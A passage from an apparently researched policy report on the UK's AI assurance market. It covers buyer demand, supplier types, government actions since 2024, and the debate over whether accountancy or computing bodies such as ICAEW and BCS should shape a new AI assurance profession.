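Compliance audit scores well partly because businesses already have compliance audits of other kinds. Houghton and King observe that respondents recognised the techniques closest to established business processes, so the 94% is weak evidence that they know how to audit an AI system. It does suggest that businesses would readily accept the term "audit". Respondents saw an audit as more formal than a test or an assessment, and as the work of an outsider. They also associated it more with compliance with high-level principles than with a system's performance, which would be a drawback if they wanted to know whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike.

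Only 10% preferred "AI assurance" as the name for this kind of work, against 30% for "AI governance". One interviewee from a bank called it "too woolly" and preferred "AI risk management", because banks already have large risk departments that can take on AI. Yet DSIT names financial services as one of the specialists' main markets. Banks seem willing to buy the checks as long as they can treat them as part of work they already do.

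Most customers wanted assurance to protect their reputations, as CDEI had found in 2021. DSIT also cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, suggesting that more UK buyers were looking to foreign legislation such as the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law. These laws were therefore already creating some demand for assurance in the UK.

Frontier estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's turnover. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so the estimate supports the idea of unmet demand but does not establish how much there is. Frontier attributed the shortfall to four barriers: information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market, coordination failure and positive externalities. A positive externality is a benefit to people who do not pay for it. For example, job applicants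 benefit when an employer has its screening software checked, but the employer pays for the checking and may buy less of it than applicants would want. Company law addresses a similar problem in financial audit by requiring many companies to pay for an audit.

Focus group participants wanted assurance to be independent. They cared as much about who provided it as about how it was done, and felt that assurance delivered only by a developer with a profit motive would not be trustworthy. One woman asked for "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". But few participants wanted to study the evidence. Participants judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth, and certificates or kitemarks, and wanted detailed information only where the stakes were high, as in medical diagnosis.

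### What suppliers offer

The current market does not match the public's preference, because the developers they distrust are its largest group of suppliers. DSIT explained that developers are the largest group because they can see how a model was built, which outsiders often cannot. It also warned that developers may lack expertise in ethics, law and sociology, and may accept risks that users of their systems would not.

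Specialists and diversified firms make up just over half of the 524 suppliers, but that does not mean half the market resembles audit. DSIT puts consulting, advice, training and tools for setting up internal procedures in one group, and technical tools for assessing AI systems in another. Accountants would keep most of the first group's work separate from assurance, and a tool in the second can produce a result without giving anyone an independent conclusion. According to the regulators' research, larger providers tended to offer audits of a system's whole life cycle, but with tailored recommendations that make the service partly consultancy. Smaller ones tended to sell lighter audits of governance.

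In 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance and no system for judging whether providers' tools and services worked. Because people rely on kitemarks, a mark issued before anyone can check the firm behind it would probably lead to the misplaced trust that CDEI wanted assurance to prevent.

A later study of defence and security suggests that buyers of AI assurance do not always seek independence. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, interviewed 15 people from government and industry. Intelligence agencies had adopted AI early, when there were few outside assurers to hire, and still did most of the checking themselves. Defence organisations had fewer skilled staff and relied more on contractors. The police hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the accuracy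 and bias of live facial recognition, and NPL subcontracted a private company. In these cases, who did the checking depended heavily on whether the organisation had the skills in-house, though some buyers also wanted an independent test of their suppliers' claims.

One official described an ambition much closer to financial audit, in which government would set the criteria and thresholds, outside firms would assure systems against them, and government would validate the results. A large public buyer can impose such an arrangement through its contracts, but the companies in DSIT's survey had no equivalent body to set their thresholds.

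### The four promised actions

DSIT promised four actions in November 2024. By autumn 2026 it had completed the second and made partial progress on the third. There is little public information about the other two.

The first was an online AI Assurance Platform to gather guidance and tools in one place. It would include AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire for companies to assess how they manage AI. DSIT opened a consultation on the questionnaire the same day. The fourth was a terminology tool to translate between the vocabularies of countries and industries, which DSIT had begun with NPL and its American counterpart. The 2025 roadmap lists neither the platform nor the terminology tool among the government's next steps.

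The second action was a roadmap for third-party assurance, due by the end of 2024. It appeared in September 2025 and led to the consortium of June 2026. DSIT had said it would consider professionalisation, citing accountancy alongside medicine and cyber security.

For the third, DSIT said it would work with the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, on research into new techniques. It promised more money for the institute's grants and an update on other funding by spring 2025. The main new commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the government announced in September 2025, for new ways to assess highly capable AI. That is over 20 times the roughly £500,000 it awarded four teams in its 2024 Fairness Innovation Challenge to develop methods of auditing AI for bias.

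The government planned to open the fund's first round in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists the fund as active in July, but also gives its start year as 2023, two years before the announcement. techUK's September conference was due to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that the first round was late and no grants had gone out. By then, NPL had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to pursue the fund's objectives. The centre's work on common measures, which assurers of every kind could use, would help to fill the gap in measurement standards that CDEI identified in 2021.

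Frontier had suggested five areas for policy: awareness, incentives to buy assurance, accreditation for products and professionals, research funding, and consortiums. The government has acted on awareness, research and a consortium, and judged the market too immature for accreditation. It has done least about incentives. Its closest step was a plan to build AI Management Essentials into government procurement, which would give companies that sell to the public sector a reason to complete the questionnaire, but they would be assessing themselves.

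## Where do the accountancy bodies fit?

A company hiring an auditor can judge quality by ICAEW's accreditation of the firm and by the ACA qualification held by its individual chartered accountants. CDEI used this example in the 2021 roadmap to show how AI assurance might recognise both firms and individuals. It listed ICAEW, BCS and UKAS among the organisations that already had some of what a new profession would need, such as expertise and members.

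AI assurance draws on many disciplines, so CDEI did not expect any one body's model to transfer in full. It wanted the bodies to test their schemes on AI and to settle who should have authority over assurance in each field, which might mean creating new bodies. It thought a single compulsory qualification was unlikely and probably undesirable, because such a requirement could keep out innovative newcomers. As a practical first step, it favoured accrediting narrow services, such as a particular certification scheme. Accrediting whole firms would require agreement on good practice across many kinds of work.

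### The promised forum

CDEI said it would bring UKAS, BCS, ICAEW and the FRC together in an AI assurance accreditation forum to develop "viable options" for a profession. It is unclear whether the forum ever met. CDEI's advisory board discussed the assurance programme in October 2022, but the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* for that month do not mention a forum. Board members suggested that CDEI learn from high-risk sectors such as nuclear power and cyber security.

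*The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (ICAEW, 2023) describes a roundtable that ICAEW held with experts from accounting, computing, data science, law, regulation and digital ethics. They debated whether AI specialists needed one general certificate or a different one for each sector, and leaned towards a general one, with sector knowledge gained through experience. They did not settle who should issue it, or whether accountancy bodies should add AI to their existing qualifications or build new ones. A partner at a large accounting firm warned that too many routes would dilute the value of any certificate, and said cyber security already had so many that it was hard to tell which were better.

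Participants in the roundtable also heard that some AI testing was under way but nobody was yet assuring systems from end to end. Another partner was nervous about the lack of clear standards for work that auditors would increasingly have to do.

CDEI published its own findings in July 2023 in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, a series of three blog posts. The series drew on conversations with experts in fields including cyber security, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety, bioethics and medical devices. Accountancy, from which CDEI had taken its five elements, is not among the fields listed, though the list may be incomplete.

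In these fields, certification was consistently one of the last parts of the system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. CDEI still wanted to start discussing it early, so that a scheme for AI could develop alongside the standards. It warned of a "race to the bottom", in which poor certificates undermine trust in good ones, and thought a scheme should be able to remove a certifier that performs badly. But setting the bar for accreditation too high could shut out start-ups with better techniques. CDEI added that a scheme's success can depend on its users. Some sustainability certificates had failed because consumers did not recognise them.

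CDEI next planned to hold an "initial workshop" to apply these lessons to AI. It described its work on a profession as only beginning and did not mention the forum. If the forum had met and produced options, CDEI would probably have referred to them here.

Accountancy did come up again in the 2024 market report, but only in DSIT's single reference to fields with robust professional regimes.

### Why the government started with individuals

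In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to help buyers identify good assurers: supporting certification or registration for individual professionals, certification for the processes they use, or accreditation for the firms that employ them. It chose to support schemes for individuals, whereas CDEI had expected to start with services.

Professional certification recognises a person's knowledge of a subject, usually gained through training. Registration assesses a person's existing skills and experience against professional standards. Some certificates relevant to AI assurance existed in 2025, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

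Process certification would apply to a method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. BSI already tests algorithms and datasets using published standards, including one on measuring bias, and a future certificate could build on this work. But certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the cost. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is harder to update as practice improves.

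The variety of AI assurance services made it difficult to write one set of requirements for accrediting the firms that sell them. UKAS has since granted BSI the first accreditation to certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, but this is of little help to a firm that tests hiring software.

The government expected a professional scheme to help firms show that their staff were competent, and to give newcomers a recognised path into the work. BCS had also called for registration of AI assurance professionals. A scheme probably also appeals because a professional body can assess people's training and conduct before anyone has agreed how much bias is acceptable, though this does not supply the missing criteria.

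The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated body. It wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework first, followed by certification or registration. This order fits CDEI's finding that certification matures late.

It suggested that certification might begin with AI auditing, as one specialism within a wider profession. Auditing is more mature than other parts of the market and particularly important for independent verification. Accountants may not have an advantage, however, because research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that AI auditors need a broader set of skills. They must judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and know the risks, the rules and the sector in which it operates. Governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy, while those who test systems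 need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

The government took cyber security as its example of a profession. The UK Cyber Security Council was set up partly because the field had no universal professional standards. It has a common standard of competence and commitment, and recognises specialisms within it. This addressed the confusion that the partner at ICAEW's roundtable had complained about. The 2025 roadmap does not name ICAEW, and its examples of established professions are teaching, dentistry and law. The closest field to accountancy that it mentions is internal auditing, in which an organisation's own auditors examine its controls and risks. It lists this with cyber security, data science, software development and privacy as a field from which people might move into AI assurance.

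### The Consortium

The government had promised a consortium that would include existing professional bodies and members of the UK's quality infrastructure, the organisations responsible for standards, measurement and accreditation. In June 2026, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. According to BCS, the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), a professional body for quality managers. The consortium also includes two independent experts: Adam Leon Smith, a fellow of BCS, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton.

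No accountancy body is among the Consortium's founders. ICAEW or the FRC may be among the observers, whom BCS does not name. Neither BCS nor the government has explained the choice of members. The list matches what the government had promised, with three organisations from the quality infrastructure and two professional bodies, so it is not evidence that anyone deliberately excluded accountants. The Consortium's vice-chair, BCS chief executive Sharron Gunn, has an accountancy qualification, with the letters FCA (fellow chartered accountant) after her name. The chair, Emma McGuigan, is a fellow of BCS.

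BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | First-year output |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
| Information access | A statement of what information assurers need for different kinds of work |
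| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards and on aligning UK professional standards with those abroad |
| Building the profession | A vision paper with recommendations on growth and future professionalisation |

The Consortium has not yet decided what form professional recognition will take, and the fifth workstream will also consider whether certification or registration is better. BCS thinks people will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) still describes AI auditing as the likely starting point for certification.

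techUK leads an industry advisory group that connects the Consortium with companies that build, buy and assure AI. Accountancy firms could have a say through this group even if their professional bodies do not have a seat.

The Consortium had published little by the autumn. In the programme for its conference of 28 September, techUK described the code, the skills framework and the work on information access as "underway". Delegates were due to compare the emerging framework with practitioners' experience, which suggests at least a draft existed.

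### What ICAEW has done

ICAEW is already active in AI assurance, though it has no formal role. Its *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) called the market's growth a considerable opportunity for accountants and said they could have a critical role in it. ICAEW held its first AI Assurance Conference in London on 19 May 2025 and scheduled a second for 6 July 2026, a month after the Consortium's launch. It also has an AI Assurance Working Group, chaired by Deloitte's Mark Cankett.

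The programme for the second event, ICAEW's *AI Assurance Conference*, included a session on how to build a profession and whether regulation or the market should lead. The panellists were Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, Julia Adamson of BCS, Tess Buckley of techUK and Matthew Forshaw of the Alan Turing Institute, who was on secondment to DSIT as its head of skills for AI assurance. So whatever its status in the Consortium, ICAEW was discussing the profession with the people responsible for creating it. The programme also listed speakers from Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, Grant Thornton and Forvis Mazars, and Deloitte was the event's partner.

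ICAEW has also worked directly with the government. Ralton's *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance* describes an event at Imperial College London that ICAEW organised with the college, DSIT, the Office for Statistics Regulation and the group Validate AI. Participants designed assurance services for imagined uses of AI in healthcare, mental health, taxation and insurance. Mark Kennedy, the host, said they worked in the spirit of assurance over financial statements. This forum was separate from the similarly named accreditation forum of 2021, which was supposed to work out options for a profession.

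ICAEW bases its case on ethics and method. Mallowah welcomed the 2025 roadmap's attention to the independence, competence and ethics of assurers, which she said matched the principles in ICAEW's own code. Accountants also have an assurance standard, ISAE 3000, and rules on conflicts of interest, which are advantages in a market where many suppliers sell both advice and assurance. But neither covers how to test a model. Mallowah trained as both a software engineer and a chartered accountant, but few members of either profession are likely to have done the same.

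### Who should do the work?

BCS puts more weight on technical understanding. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports that Dan Howl, head of policy at BCS, said during a panel at the first conference that assurers needed to understand what AI models can and cannot do. His examples of the knowledge required were basic statistics and Bayesian probability, a way of revising how likely something is as evidence comes in. He recommended building on the Skills Framework for the Information Age, an international description of computing skills that BCS already uses.

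BCS differs from ICAEW in emphasis. It also wants assurers to have professional judgement and a grounding in ethics, and it explains AI assurance to the public by comparing it with financial audit. Both bodies have an interest in the outcome, since a new profession could bring them members and training fees. BCS has so far been more successful in shaping policy. It said the 2025 roadmap reflected its members' long-standing recommendations, and nine months later it was leading the Consortium. Its ambitions also go beyond assurance, as its deputy president called for the whole AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

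Accountancy firms do not claim that audit training is enough for AI assurance. Gareth James, a partner at EY, told the same panel that anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used one and been involved in building one. EY gives staff that experience by trying out AI on its own systems before offering it to clients. Its AI assurance staff include people from other disciplines, such as Frank De Jonghe, who trained as a theoretical physicist.

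Cari Miller, who runs the US-based Center for Inclusive Change, called AI assurance a "team sport". She divided the work into three parts: how an organisation oversees its AI, how well a system performs, and how its design handles data. She said performance testing needs a data scientist, whereas an organisational psychologist may be better suited to examining governance. Systems also need different tests depending on their use, as with a cancer-detection tool and a hiring system. On this view, an accountant might plan the engagement and protect its independence while others do much of the testing, but no single existing qualification would cover the whole job.

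It is still unclear which body the members of mixed teams should answer to. Howl suggested, as one option, that the different specialists could professionalise within a single body, and that a "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance" might help to make them accountable to employers, regulators and the public. A new institute would avoid forcing data scientists into an accountancy body or lawyers into a computing one, but it would have to earn the recognition that existing bodies have. The CQI wants AI assurance to rest on established principles of quality management.

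Evidence from practitioners supports the case for some kind of common structure, though not for any particular body. techUK's research on responsible AI practitioners found unclear job roles, no established career paths and no standard training, and techUK says practitioners are largely piecing the work together themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a study with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, examines how the field could professionalise as governments turn towards deregulation. According to Computer Weekly, it concludes that market incentives can replace formal regulation only if organisations create shared definitions and practices. Professor Lukasz Szpruch told ICAEW's first conference that even AI assurance itself had no fixed definition.

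A voluntary scheme would also give the new profession less authority than accountants have. The Ada Lovelace Institute's web page for the same project, *Quality assurance*, cites chartered surveyors and accountants as examples of professions with legally protected titles. The Consortium's code will be voluntary, and nothing in its plans would stop an unregistered firm from selling AI audits. Registration will therefore matter mainly if buyers, insurers or regulators start asking for it.
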